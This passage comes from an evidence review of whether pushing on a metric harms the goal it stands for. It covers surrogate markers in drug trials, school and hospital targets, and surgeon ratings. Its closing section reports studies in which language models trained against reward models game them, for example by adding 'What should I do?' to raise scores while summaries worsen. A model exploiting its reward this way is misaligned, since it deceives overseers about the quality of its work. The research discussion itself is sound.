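effect on survival = effect through the marker + all other effects.

CAST found about five extra deaths per hundred patients, but it measured only the drugs' net effect on deaths. The drugs caused those five deaths in other ways if suppressing the extra beats did nothing for survival, or six deaths if suppressing them prevented one.

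Fleming and DeMets list several ways a marker can fail. A marker may lie outside the process that causes the illness, as a fever chart does, so improving it achieves nothing. An illness may also have several causes, so treating the one behind the marker helps less than expected. Neither failure makes a patient worse off than with no treatment. A treatment that harms patients usually does so through an unintended effect, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important reason markers fail.

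The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging whether a marker might mislead, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out:

1. Might the treatment harm patients in some way that bypasses the marker?
2. Might something else explain why people with a better marker do better?
3. Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

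CAST and ILLUMINATE illustrate the first two questions. The third shows that a treatment can do harm without any side effects. Suppose a drug raises a marker in 80 patients whose survival doesn't depend on it, and lowers it in 20 patients whose survival does (the numbers are invented):

| | 80 patients | 20 patients | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the marker, in points | +10 | −10 | +6 |
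| Months of life from each extra point | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Months of life gained from the drug | 0 | −10 | −2 |

On average, the drug improves the marker and a better marker lengthens life, yet the drug shortens life by two months. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) argues more generally that the paradox can occur even when the marker has been proven to cause better outcomes.

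### Markers that led to better outcomes

Many treatments that improve a marker also help patients. Fleming and DeMets, who are generally sceptical of surrogate markers, cite a programme that treated mildly raised blood pressure, starting with diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water and salt). The programme reduced deaths by 17%, and a later trial in older people confirmed the benefit. Fleming and DeMets still thought that relying on blood pressure could mislead doctors about newer types of drug, whose other effects nobody had tested.

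Whether lowering cholesterol prevents deaths depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and early drugs, which lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and deaths overall rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and reduced deaths by 30%. It lowered cholesterol much further than the older treatments had, and seems to have had fewer harmful effects.

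In HIV, a count of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys, measures some of the damage, while viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, measures the cause of the disease. By 1996 trials had shown that changes in CD4 count did not capture the full effect of a treatment on AIDS or death. Fleming and DeMets also doubted viral load, because the new protease inhibitors reduced it sharply but only for a short time. Combinations of drugs soon kept it low for years, and deaths from AIDS fell steeply.

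A marker is therefore more trustworthy if it lies on the main route by which the disease harms people and the treatment changes it by a lot and for a long time. A treatment that meets both conditions can still have a dangerous side effect. The best evidence that it doesn't is a set of trials in which similar treatments improved both the marker and survival.

### How researchers validate a marker

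*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on cancer trials, calls for evidence of trial-level surrogacy, which means that treatments with a larger effect on the marker also have a larger effect on survival. Showing that patients with a better marker live longer isn't enough. To check for trial-level surrogacy, researchers compare the two effects across many trials. They can then calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the marker that makes a benefit to patients likely.

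*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. A better marker value must never be associated with a worse outcome. The treatment must shift the whole range of marker values upwards, not just the average. Treated patients must also do at least as well as untreated patients with the same marker value. CAST's drugs surely violated this last condition, but researchers could discover that only by counting deaths, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary.

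Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, try to address this problem. They start from one study that measured both the marker and the outcome, and a new study that measured only the marker. They vary the relationship between marker and outcome many times and calculate how often the new treatment would harm patients, whereas most methods assume that the relationship is the same in both studies. Harm is unlikely if only extreme changes to the relationship produce it, but if small changes are enough, a good result on the marker is not reassuring. Researchers still have to decide how large a change is plausible, and they can't work that out from a single earlier study.

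With more studies, researchers can estimate the variation among them instead of assuming it. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) uses several earlier studies to estimate the chance that a treatment in a new study will improve the marker but harm patients. Its simulations assume 10 or 25 earlier studies, which is probably more than exist for most new markers.

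Regulators often have to decide with less evidence. The FDA can approve a drug early because it improves a marker, under a programme that Hsiao and colleagues call controversial. They describe two drugs that the FDA approved because of a marker. It first approved Jardiance, a diabetes drug, because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later a trial showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. It approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it removed plaque from the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Aducanumab fits only the weak claim, because Hsiao and colleagues report no benefit rather than a worse outcome.

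These methods assess one marker at a time, so they don't show how often markers mislead doctors in general. Lists of failures don't show it either. For a table of 16 misleading surrogates in Healthy Skepticism's *International News*, the compilers used no formal selection criteria and included only markers linked to proven harm, partly because such cases were "more attention grabbing". CAST, ACCORD and ILLUMINATE are also famous largely because harm attracts attention.

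### From one treatment to a policy

Each of the three trials tested a particular way of improving a marker. ILLUMINATE shows that torcetrapib was dangerous, but not that people should avoid raising their HDL by exercising. Stopping a trial early also tends to exaggerate an effect, because researchers stop when the difference between the groups happens to look large. This matters little for CAST, where the difference was very large, but more for ACCORD.

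A policy that sets a numerical target, such as one for a hospital, lets doctors choose among many treatments. If a health service in the mid-1990s had told its doctors to lower cholesterol, some might have prescribed simvastatin, which cut deaths by 30% in its trial, and others might have used older treatments, which as a group did not reduce deaths. The policy's effect would have depended on which treatments the doctors chose, so no trial of a single drug could have predicted it.

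## Natural experiments in schools and hospitals

Governments rarely assign targets at random the way drug trials assign treatments. They usually impose a target on every school or hospital at once, or on the ones that worry them most. To find out how the target affected learning or health, researchers look for a comparison group that the policy's rules happened to create. Economists call such a study a natural experiment.

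### How rules create a comparison group

Suppose a state sanctions every school where fewer than 40% of pupils pass an exam. A school with a pass rate of 39% is probably much like one with 41%, but the state sanctions only the first. If the first school's pupils later do better than the second's, the sanction is a likely cause. Researchers can also use changes in the cut-off. A school whose pass rate stays at 42% is safe when the cut-off is 30% and at risk of sanctions when it is 45%, so researchers can compare pupils who attended the same school under different amounts of pressure.

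A staggered start lets researchers compare states that have adopted a target with states that haven't. Suppose deaths fall from 10 to 8 per hundred patients in a state that adopts the target, and from 10 to 7 in states that don't. The target then seems to have caused one extra death per hundred patients, even though deaths fell everywhere.

Both methods assume that the groups would have had similar results without the policy, which can be wrong for several reasons. Some schools at 39% may find a trick that gets them to 40%, so the schools just above the line may be those whose headteachers are best at gaming the measure. A new curriculum may arrive in the same year as the target. The policy may also affect the comparison group, for example if good teachers leave threatened schools for safe ones. A further limit is that a cut-off can only be used to estimate the effect on those near it, so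 a study of schools around 40% provides little evidence about a school at 90%.

### Chicago's high-stakes tests

In the 1996–97 school year, Chicago attached serious consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and could dismiss or reassign the staff if results did not improve. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades (aged roughly 8 to 14) had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. Those who failed went to summer school and retook the exam, and those who failed again usually repeated the grade.

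The policy covered all of Chicago's schools at once, so none were left for comparison. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, instead compared pupils' scores with those predicted from the trend before the policy. By 2000 they were about 0.30 standard deviations higher than predicted in mathematics and 0.20 higher in reading. Jacob also compared Chicago with other Midwestern cities that had no such policy, including St. Louis and Milwaukee. Their scores tracked Chicago's closely from 1993 to 1996, then stayed roughly flat while Chicago's rose sharply.

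The metric clearly responded to the policy. To see whether learning had improved too, Jacob used a state exam that Chicago pupils also took but that played no part in the policy. Like the policy's own test, it was timed and multiple-choice, though it reportedly put more weight on critical thinking and problem-solving. Scores on the state exam kept rising after 1996, but in most grades no faster than before. After adjusting for the earlier trend and for changes in the schools' intake, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on these scores.

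That estimate may not show that the policy harmed learning, because the trend it relies on is suspect. Before the policy, the state exam was the one that mattered, because newspapers compared schools by its results and, from 1995, the state used them to put weak schools on a watch list. Some of the earlier improvement may therefore have come from coaching for that exam, and score growth would have slowed once teachers turned to coaching for the other one. Harm from the policy would also be unlikely in the highest-achieving schools, which were in no danger of probation, yet those were the schools where state exam scores fell behind. Scores did not clearly change in the lowest-achieving schools, where the pressure was greatest.

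Some of the extra points on the Iowa test came from narrower skills and greater effort. The city had used the same version of the test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could compare answers to identical questions:

- In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, such as arithmetic, and by only 1.7 on harder ones, such as estimation and word problems.
- In reading, it rose by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 on the last fifth, probably because pupils now kept trying until the end.

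Better arithmetic is still learning, but the first result means that the gains were less general than the total score suggested. Extra stamina in an exam is closer to gaming, though a pupil who used to give up halfway may have known more than the old scores showed.

Scores also improved in science and social studies, which did not count, but the gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large. Weaker pupils gained less than stronger ones in science and social studies. Jacob infers that schools moved time away from these subjects, especially for struggling pupils. This effort diversion seems to have slowed progress in the two subjects without reversing it.

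Schools also changed who sat the test. By 1998 the share of pupils in special education, whose scores often did not count, had risen by 14% to 24%, depending on the grade. Schools also held more pupils back in grades where the promotion rule did not apply, which gave those pupils an extra year to prepare. In the second grade, the share of pupils held back doubled in 1997. Jacob found little good evidence on how special education or repeating a year affected pupils, so it is unclear whether these changes harmed them.

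Some teachers cheated. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt searched Chicago's answer sheets for suspicious patterns, such as a sudden jump in a class's scores. They estimated that a teacher or administrator seriously cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common under the new policy, but Jacob reports that the increase could explain only an extremely small part of the city's gains.

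The Chicago evidence therefore strongly supports the weak claim. Anyone who judged the city's schools by the Iowa test alone would have greatly overestimated how much their pupils' knowledge had improved. The evidence gives little support to the strong claim, because scores on the other exam and in subjects the metric did not cover kept improving. But these are still test scores, and the study did not follow the pupils into adulthood.

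### Texas pupils ten years later

In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed 887,713 pupils who started high school in Texas between 1995 and 1999. State records linked each pupil's exam results to college enrolment, degrees and wages. These outcomes are much closer to what people want from a school than a second exam is, and a school can't raise them by drilling pupils.

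Texas rated its high schools mainly by how many tenth-graders, aged about 15 or 16, passed exams in reading, writing and mathematics. It calculated pass rates separately for white, African American, Hispanic and poor pupils, and the lowest rate decided the school's rating. The ratings, from lowest to highest, were "Low-Performing", "Acceptable", "Recognized" and "Exemplary". Newspapers printed full pages of them. Low-Performing schools had to undergo an evaluation, after which the state could replace their staff or close them, while highly rated schools could win a small cash bonus.

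A school needed a pass rate of 25% to be rated Acceptable in 1995, and this threshold rose by five points a year, to 50% in 2000. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk the next without changing. Deming and colleagues predicted each school's pass rates from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores to identify the years when it was in danger of a low rating or within reach of a high one. They compared pupils in those years with pupils at the same school in years when its rating was not in doubt.

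#### Schools avoiding a low rating

In schools at risk of being rated Low-Performing, nearly all the benefit went to pupils who had failed an exam in the eighth grade. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to pass the tenth-grade mathematics exam on time, 1.9 points more likely to attend a four-year college and 1.3 points more likely to earn a degree. At 25 they earned about $298 more a year, or roughly 2%. The college gains are large, given that only about 10% of all Texas pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam went to a four-year college and 5% earned a degree.

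Pupils who had passed their eighth-grade exams became slightly less likely to pass mathematics on time. Teachers may have given them less attention, but there was no clear effect on their degrees or earnings. When Deming and colleagues predicted risk in a second way, which also accounted for changes in each year's intake, this small loss disappeared and the gains were spread more evenly.

The pupils seem to have learned more mathematics. They passed more maths courses, including advanced ones well beyond the exam's roughly eighth-grade material. Once Deming and colleagues adjusted for these courses, the effects on degrees and earnings almost vanished. The extra mathematics is therefore a plausible explanation for those effects, but the adjustment can't prove it, because pupils who take more mathematics may differ in other ways.

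#### Schools seeking a higher rating

Schools close to becoming Recognized faced the same exams and the same rules. On average, their pupils did no better on the tests, in college or at work. Pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam were 1.8 percentage points less likely to attend a four-year college and 0.7 points less likely to earn a degree, and at 25 they earned $748 less a year, or about 5%. The second way of predicting risk put the drop in college attendance at 2.8 points.

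The likely cause is special education, where pupils could sit the exam without their scores counting towards the school's rating. In schools seeking a higher rating, low-scoring pupils became 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education for the first time, which more than doubled the usual rate. They no longer had to pass the exam to graduate, and they took less mathematics. The loss in college attendance and earnings disappeared when Deming and colleagues adjusted for special education, though this evidence has the same weakness as the adjustment for mathematics.

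These pupils were, if anything, slightly more likely to finish high school, apparently because more of them received special education diplomas. A study that measured only graduation might have reported a modest success.

#### Why one policy had both effects

The two kinds of school differed in how they could most easily improve their ratings. A typical school at risk of a low rating had 212 pupils in each year group, about 93 of whom (44%) had failed eighth-grade mathematics. It could not plausibly put half of them into special education, so it had to teach them. A typical school within reach of a high rating had 114 pupils in a year group, of whom about 18 had failed. Moving four or five of them into special education might be enough to get the high rating.

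The models of diverted effort would predict this. A reward makes people look for the easiest way to raise the metric, and whether that helps the underlying goal depends on what the easiest way is. In one group of schools it was more mathematics, and in the other it was paperwork. The experiments with teacher bonuses in Kenya and India suggest the same thing, since the Kenyan schools had an easier way to raise their scores than the Indian ones.

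Texas required a pass rate of 25–50% at one threshold and 70–80% at the other, but the schools near the two thresholds also differed in size, poverty and past results. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a stricter standard, and the study doesn't show that the large, poor schools would have started to harm their pupils if the state had required 80%.

#### How far the Texas results go

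The strong claim looks true for low-scoring pupils in schools seeking a higher rating. They ended up worse off than similar pupils who attended the same schools under less pressure. But the comparison pupils also sat the exams, and their schools also had ratings. The comparison therefore shows that added pressure left pupils worse off, but not whether they would have done better in a Texas without any ratings. The state's records did not go back far enough to allow a comparison with pupils from before the policy.

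The harm also applies to a minority of pupils. Across all pupils in these schools, the estimated effects on college and earnings were negative but could easily be due to chance. Whether the policy harmed education as a whole depends on how one weighs that minority's losses against the gains of low-scoring pupils elsewhere.

The comparison seems fairly trustworthy. Some schools would have been at risk because of, for example, their Hispanic pupils' results, but had slightly too few Hispanic pupils for the group to count. Effects at these schools were close to zero, as one would expect if the rating caused the effects found elsewhere. The evidence is better for schools avoiding a low rating than for those seeking a high one, because the higher standard changed only twice in the period. The records omit people who left Texas, but Deming and colleagues found no sign that pressure on a school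 changed how many left.

### England's four-hour target

Since 2004, emergency departments in English hospitals have had a target for the share of patients they admit, discharge or transfer within four hours of arrival. The target was 98% at first and 95% from November 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed it in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had waited more than four hours, which was more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. Managers could also lose their jobs. The metric was the share of patients dealt with within four hours, and the goal was good emergency care, including survival.

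Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no obvious comparison group, because the four-hour target applied to the whole country and nobody had systematically collected data on waits before it began. They also could not simply compare patients who left just before four hours with those who left just after, because staff were deliberately moving patients across that line, which would make the two groups differ.

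They used the movement itself as evidence, a method called bunching:

1. A graph of waiting times has a tall spike just before four hours. A major American hospital without the target had no such spike.
2. Gruber and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the parts of the graph far from four hours, where they assumed the target had no effect. The curve estimates what the waits would have been without the spike.
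3. The difference between the curve and the real waits is the effect of the target on waiting.
4. Patients who leave just before four hours now include some who would otherwise have stayed longer, and those patients tend to be sicker. Gruber and colleagues calculated how many deaths to expect from this mixture of patients.
5. The difference between expected and actual deaths is the effect of the target on deaths.

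The target shortened affected patients' waits by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target left an average of 59 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days were 14% lower among affected patients. The gap narrowed to about 3% after a year, which suggests that some of the patients saved were very ill and died within months. The final version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), gives the same figures for the wait and for 30-day deaths.

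Here, hitting a crude metric brought patients closer to the goal, probably because long waits delay treatment. Deaths fell more among groups of patients whose waits shortened more, and the drop did not depend on how many extra patients the hospital admitted. In a summary of their research on VoxEU, Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons between groups don't prove that shorter waits saved the lives. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England that fits the explanation that delays cause harm. The study found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving.

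The result rests on two assumptions. One is that the patients staff hurried through were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours. If staff had picked healthier patients, deaths just before four hours would look low simply because those patients were healthier. Gruber and colleagues checked this with characteristics the target can't change, such as age, and found little difference. They could not check characteristics missing from the records.

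The other assumption is that the target did not affect patients with very short or very long waits. Once a patient has waited five hours, the hospital has already missed the target and gains nothing by hurrying. If staff left such patients until last, some may have waited beyond the six hours and forty minutes that Gruber and colleagues treat as the limit of the target's influence, and the results would omit any harm to them. They present evidence that this did not happen, but it is the most worrying possibility in a study that reports lives saved.

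They also estimated what would happen if the incentive disappeared while the staff, buildings and computer systems stayed the same. This short-term baseline differs from an England that had never had the target, because hospitals reorganised their emergency departments to meet it.

### Gaming that hurts patients and gaming that doesn't

Critics of English health targets often point to gaming, and the four-hour target provides examples of several kinds.

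The simplest way to game a waiting-time target is to record a false time. If staff recorded waits honestly, the digits 0 to 9 should appear about equally often as the last digit of the minutes. Gruber and colleagues used this to look for invented times and concluded that hospitals had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of records. They add that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. A hospital willing to falsify its records freely would surely have closed such a small gap. Where staff did falsify a time, the patient's care did not change.

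A second method was to admit patients to a ward shortly before the deadline. Admissions rose noticeably, but the extra patients received very little further treatment, so many of them seem to have been admitted just to meet the target. These admissions cost money, and government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by roughly 5%. The patients don't appear to have been worse off on average, though they may have spent a needless night in hospital, and a patient with a greater need may have waited longer for the bed.

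The most serious accusation against the target is that it made waiting times override medical judgment. A medical student complained that patients' names lit up on a screen after three hours, and that managers then wanted them out of the department, whatever was wrong with them. A nurse remembered the time before the target as worse, with people lying on trolleys for 12 hours. Both accounts may be accurate. The target did change doctors' decisions, as they ordered more tests and admitted more people, but it is estimated to have improved survival.

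### Published death rates of heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York State began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery to the heart. From 1992 it also named individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published its first figures for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. A poor figure could ruin a surgeon's reputation, so publication had much the same effect as a numerical target, though nobody set one. The metric was the death rate among patients who had the operation, and the goal was the health of everyone with serious heart disease.

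The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon who examines a patient knows more than the database does. Two patients may both have "diabetes" on their records when one is far sicker, and the surgeon can turn that one away. An example with invented numbers shows what could follow. Of 100 patients, 80 are fairly healthy and 20 are very ill:

| | Deaths per 100 with surgery | Deaths per 100 without surgery |
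|---|---|---|
| Fairly healthy patients | 1 | 2 |
| Very ill patients | 10 | 20 |

If surgeons operate on all 100 patients, about three die, and the published death rate is about 3%. If they turn away the very ill, the published rate falls to 1%, but about five of the 100 die, because the patients who raise the published rate are also the ones who benefit most from the operation.

Early studies of New York's figures reported dramatic improvements, but they counted only patients who had the operation, so they could not have detected this problem. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) instead followed elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had a bypass. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons have little influence over who arrives. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania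 with changes in other states over the same years.

Surgeons shifted towards healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before. That cost fell by 7.0% between 1990 and 1994 among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and stayed level in the rest of the country. Among heart attack patients as a whole, it rose by similar amounts everywhere, so the two states' patients had not become healthier in general. In a separate survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the published figures.

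Heart attack patients in the two states became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but the whole increase was among those who had not been in hospital in the previous year. Angioplasty, in which doctors instead widen the artery with a small balloon, became less common. Patients also waited longer for treatment. According to a summary by the University of Bristol, hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the published figures did not cover.

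Publication also had the benefit of making very ill heart attack patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues found that, on balance, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. These outcomes included deaths, further heart attacks and heart failure in the following year. They concluded that the policy left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

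This is a fall below the baseline, because the comparison states published no such figures on surgeons. As in the trials of drugs that improved a marker and harmed patients, the metric missed the harm completely. But the drug trials had random assignment, whereas here only two states adopted the policy, so anything else that changed heart care in New York and Pennsylvania in the early 1990s could have produced part of the result. The shift towards healthier patients appeared with each starting date that Dranove and colleagues tried for New York, but two states are too few to rule out a coincidence.

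The study also ends in 1994, soon after publication began, so it would miss any benefits that took years to appear, such as poor surgeons improving, retiring or losing their patients to better ones. Heart attack patients accounted for only about a quarter of bypass operations on the elderly, and the effect on the other patients could have been better or worse.

### The dispute over hospital readmissions

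Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people, reduces its payments to hospitals whose patients are too often readmitted soon after going home. The policy uses the readmission rate as a metric for recovery, but the rate can improve when patients do worse, because a patient who dies at home is not readmitted. A hospital could also lower its rate by treating returning patients in the emergency department without admitting them, which might be sensible for some and dangerous for others.

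Studies by Wadhera and colleagues, Khera and colleagues, and the economist Atul Gupta reached differing conclusions about whether the penalty affected deaths. Researchers can disagree even when they use similar records, because the answer depends heavily on the period they study. Suppose deaths in the month after discharge were 7.0% and then 7.5% in two periods before the penalty, and 8.0% after it. Comparing the last two figures suggests that the penalty did harm, but extending the earlier trend gives 8.0% anyway, which suggests it had no effect.

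Comparing hospitals that faced a large penalty with hospitals that faced little or none removes any trend they all share. But if the second group also worked to reduce readmissions, perhaps because managers feared a later penalty, the comparison will understate the policy's effects, whether beneficial or harmful.

Changes in record-keeping also make the results hard to interpret. Researchers use the diagnoses that hospitals record to adjust for how ill patients are. If hospitals start to record more of each patient's illnesses, their patients look sicker, and the adjusted rates of readmission and death fall even though nobody is healthier. Without the adjustment, a real change in who gets admitted could look like better or worse care. As long as the main studies disagree, the penalty is poor evidence for or against the strong claim.

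### The results side by side

The designs in the last column are weaker than random assignment, and the judgments of their strength are relative to one another.

| Target | Effect on the metric | Effect on an independent measure of the goal | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago test scores | Large rise | No clear change on the state exam beyond its earlier trend; smaller gains in untested subjects | Moderate: the whole city started at once, so the comparison is with earlier trends and other cities |
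| Texas schools avoiding a low rating | More pupils passed | More college attendance and degrees; higher earnings for low-scoring pupils | Fairly strong: same schools in safer years |
| Texas schools seeking a high rating | No clear rise in scores; more weak pupils exempt | No clear effect overall; less college and lower earnings for low-scoring pupils | Moderate to strong: same method, but the standard moved less |
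| England's four-hour limit | Waits 21 minutes shorter for affected patients | Deaths within 30 days 14% lower for affected patients | Moderate: very large data, but an estimated comparison |
| Published death rates for bypass surgery | Surgeons chose healthier patients, which flatters the figures | Worse outcomes for heart attack patients, especially the sickest | Moderate: many comparison states, but only two with the policy |

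## Experiments on machine learning and online platforms

Machine learning provides the most direct test of the strong claim because researchers can set the target themselves and raise the optimisation pressure in small steps. They can save a copy of the program after each step, measure the goal separately on every copy, and compare the results with the original program. In schools, researchers usually have to wait for a government to impose a stricter target before they can study its effects. Machine learning experiments still need a good separate measure of the goal, and in several of them that measure is another program.

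### Overfitting

Suppose a developer trains a program to recognise cats in photographs. The goal is accuracy on new photographs, and the metric is accuracy on the training photographs. At first both improve. Later the program learns incidental details in the training photographs, such as the sofas under many of the cats, and its accuracy on new photographs can then decline. Maier and colleagues give the example of a program that associates leaves with insects, and so may not recognise an insect on an unusual background.

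Overfitting of this kind normally produces a fall from the peak, because an overfitted program will usually still recognise more cats than an untrained one, which can only guess. A program that predicts numbers can do much worse, since nothing limits the size of its errors. Sohl-Dickstein illustrates this with three models that each fit a curve to the same ten points. They differ in their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

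- With 4 parameters, the model is too simple to hit every point, but its curve follows them roughly.
- With 10, it can just hit all ten points, but only by swinging wildly between them. Its predictions for new values are extremely poor, and a flat line through the average might well do better.
- With 10,000, it hits all ten points and its curve stays smooth.

Sohl-Dickstein extends the idea of overfitting to institutions and suggests that they could borrow machine learning's remedies for it. Just as researchers penalise extreme solutions, a court might charge a company fees that rise steeply with the number of lawsuits it files. Researchers also add random noise to training, and a teacher might similarly give tests on unannounced dates, which would make cramming less useful.

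The model with 10,000 parameters fits the ten points as well as the model with 10 parameters does, but performance on the goal doesn't get worse, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that very large models often avoid the effect, and that making models bigger "works surprisingly well". He still thinks it would be a terrible idea to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

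He is probably right, but the reason also weakens the analogy. In overfitting, the metric and the goal are the same quantity measured on different examples, so a large enough model can do well on both. A school's metric usually leaves out part of the goal, and a teacher with a fixed number of hours can't always avoid the trade-off between the two by becoming more capable. Overfitting is therefore a good source of ideas about institutions but weak evidence about them. Experiments in which the metric and the goal are different quantities are more relevant.

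### Summaries that people judged

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to write summaries of Reddit posts that people would think were good. They paid people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on the choices, and then optimised a language model to get high scores from the reward model.

Within limits, the training worked very well. People preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by the Reddit users in 61% of comparisons, versus 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, but most of it remained after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length.

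To test how far optimisation could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model. They varied the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, because a weaker penalty allows more optimisation. People then compared each model's summaries with ones written by humans. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually higher rewards went with worse summaries.

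Summary quality fell from its peak, and the evidence for this is good because people judged quality directly. The judges agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the judges were about as reliable as anyone could expect. The reversed correlation shows that harder optimisation was making the summaries worse, but it does not by itself show whether they ended up worse than the original model's.

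Some of the reward models' mistakes were easy to exploit. On one part of Reddit, people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of these stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller of two reward models gave the altered summary the higher score about two times in three, so a language model could have raised its reward by adding the question to all its summaries. The larger reward model did so only about one time in four.

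Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, an older metric that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE agreed with the judges about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained to imitate people. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. This result fits only the weak claim, because those summaries were better than the earlier ones.

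The researchers then optimised ROUGE directly, by generating up to 2,048 summaries of a post and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. So a better metric allowed more optimisation before quality declined and gave a better result at the peak, but it did not remove the problem.

### The shape of the decline

Having people judge enough answers to draw a precise curve is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, using that model's score as the metric and the gold model's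 score as the goal.

They used two methods of optimisation. One was best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The other was reinforcement learning, in which training changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. They measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The gold score R then followed two simple formulas:

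- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

In both, α determines how fast the goal improves at first, and β determines how strongly it then declines. The original model's gold score is zero by definition, so a negative R would mean a score worse than the original model's.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for values up to 60,000. Because they chose it before seeing the results for the larger values, the good fit is much less likely to be an accident.

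Gao and colleagues describe a gold score that rises and then falls from its peak. The formulas imply that it would eventually fall below the baseline as well, but how soon depends on the method. With best-of-n, the score returns to its baseline of zero at twice the d of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so if the peak came at 1,000 answers per question, the score would not return to zero until about 50 billion.

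With reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the d of the peak. In these experiments d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would return to its starting score after about 2,700. A developer could easily train for that long by mistake. Both calculations extrapolate from the formulas, though, and a formula that fits the first part of a decline may not fit the rest.

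Gao and colleagues also found that the decline was milder with larger reward models and with more comparisons, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This result is mildly reassuring about more capable models, but it comes from only two sizes of language model.

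Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is the extremal variant in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. Normally distributed, independent errors would not be enough to cause the decline, as the statistical models of selection showed.

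### When the true reward is also a model

The gold model was only a stand-in for people's judgment, and one of Gao and colleagues' own examples shows how much that matters. They asked a language model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the answer with the highest metric out of more and more attempts:

| Number of answers | Subject of the chosen answer | Metric | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
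| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer to the riddle is a sponge. The metric scored a tornado far higher, which is the kind of mistake the experiment was designed to find. But the gold model was also wrong, giving its highest score to a long sentence about potholes. Judged by that score, choosing from 30,000 answers worked better than choosing from 10. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions don't follow the averages closely, so the example isn't evidence about the overall curve, but it does show that the gold score can rise while the answers get worse.

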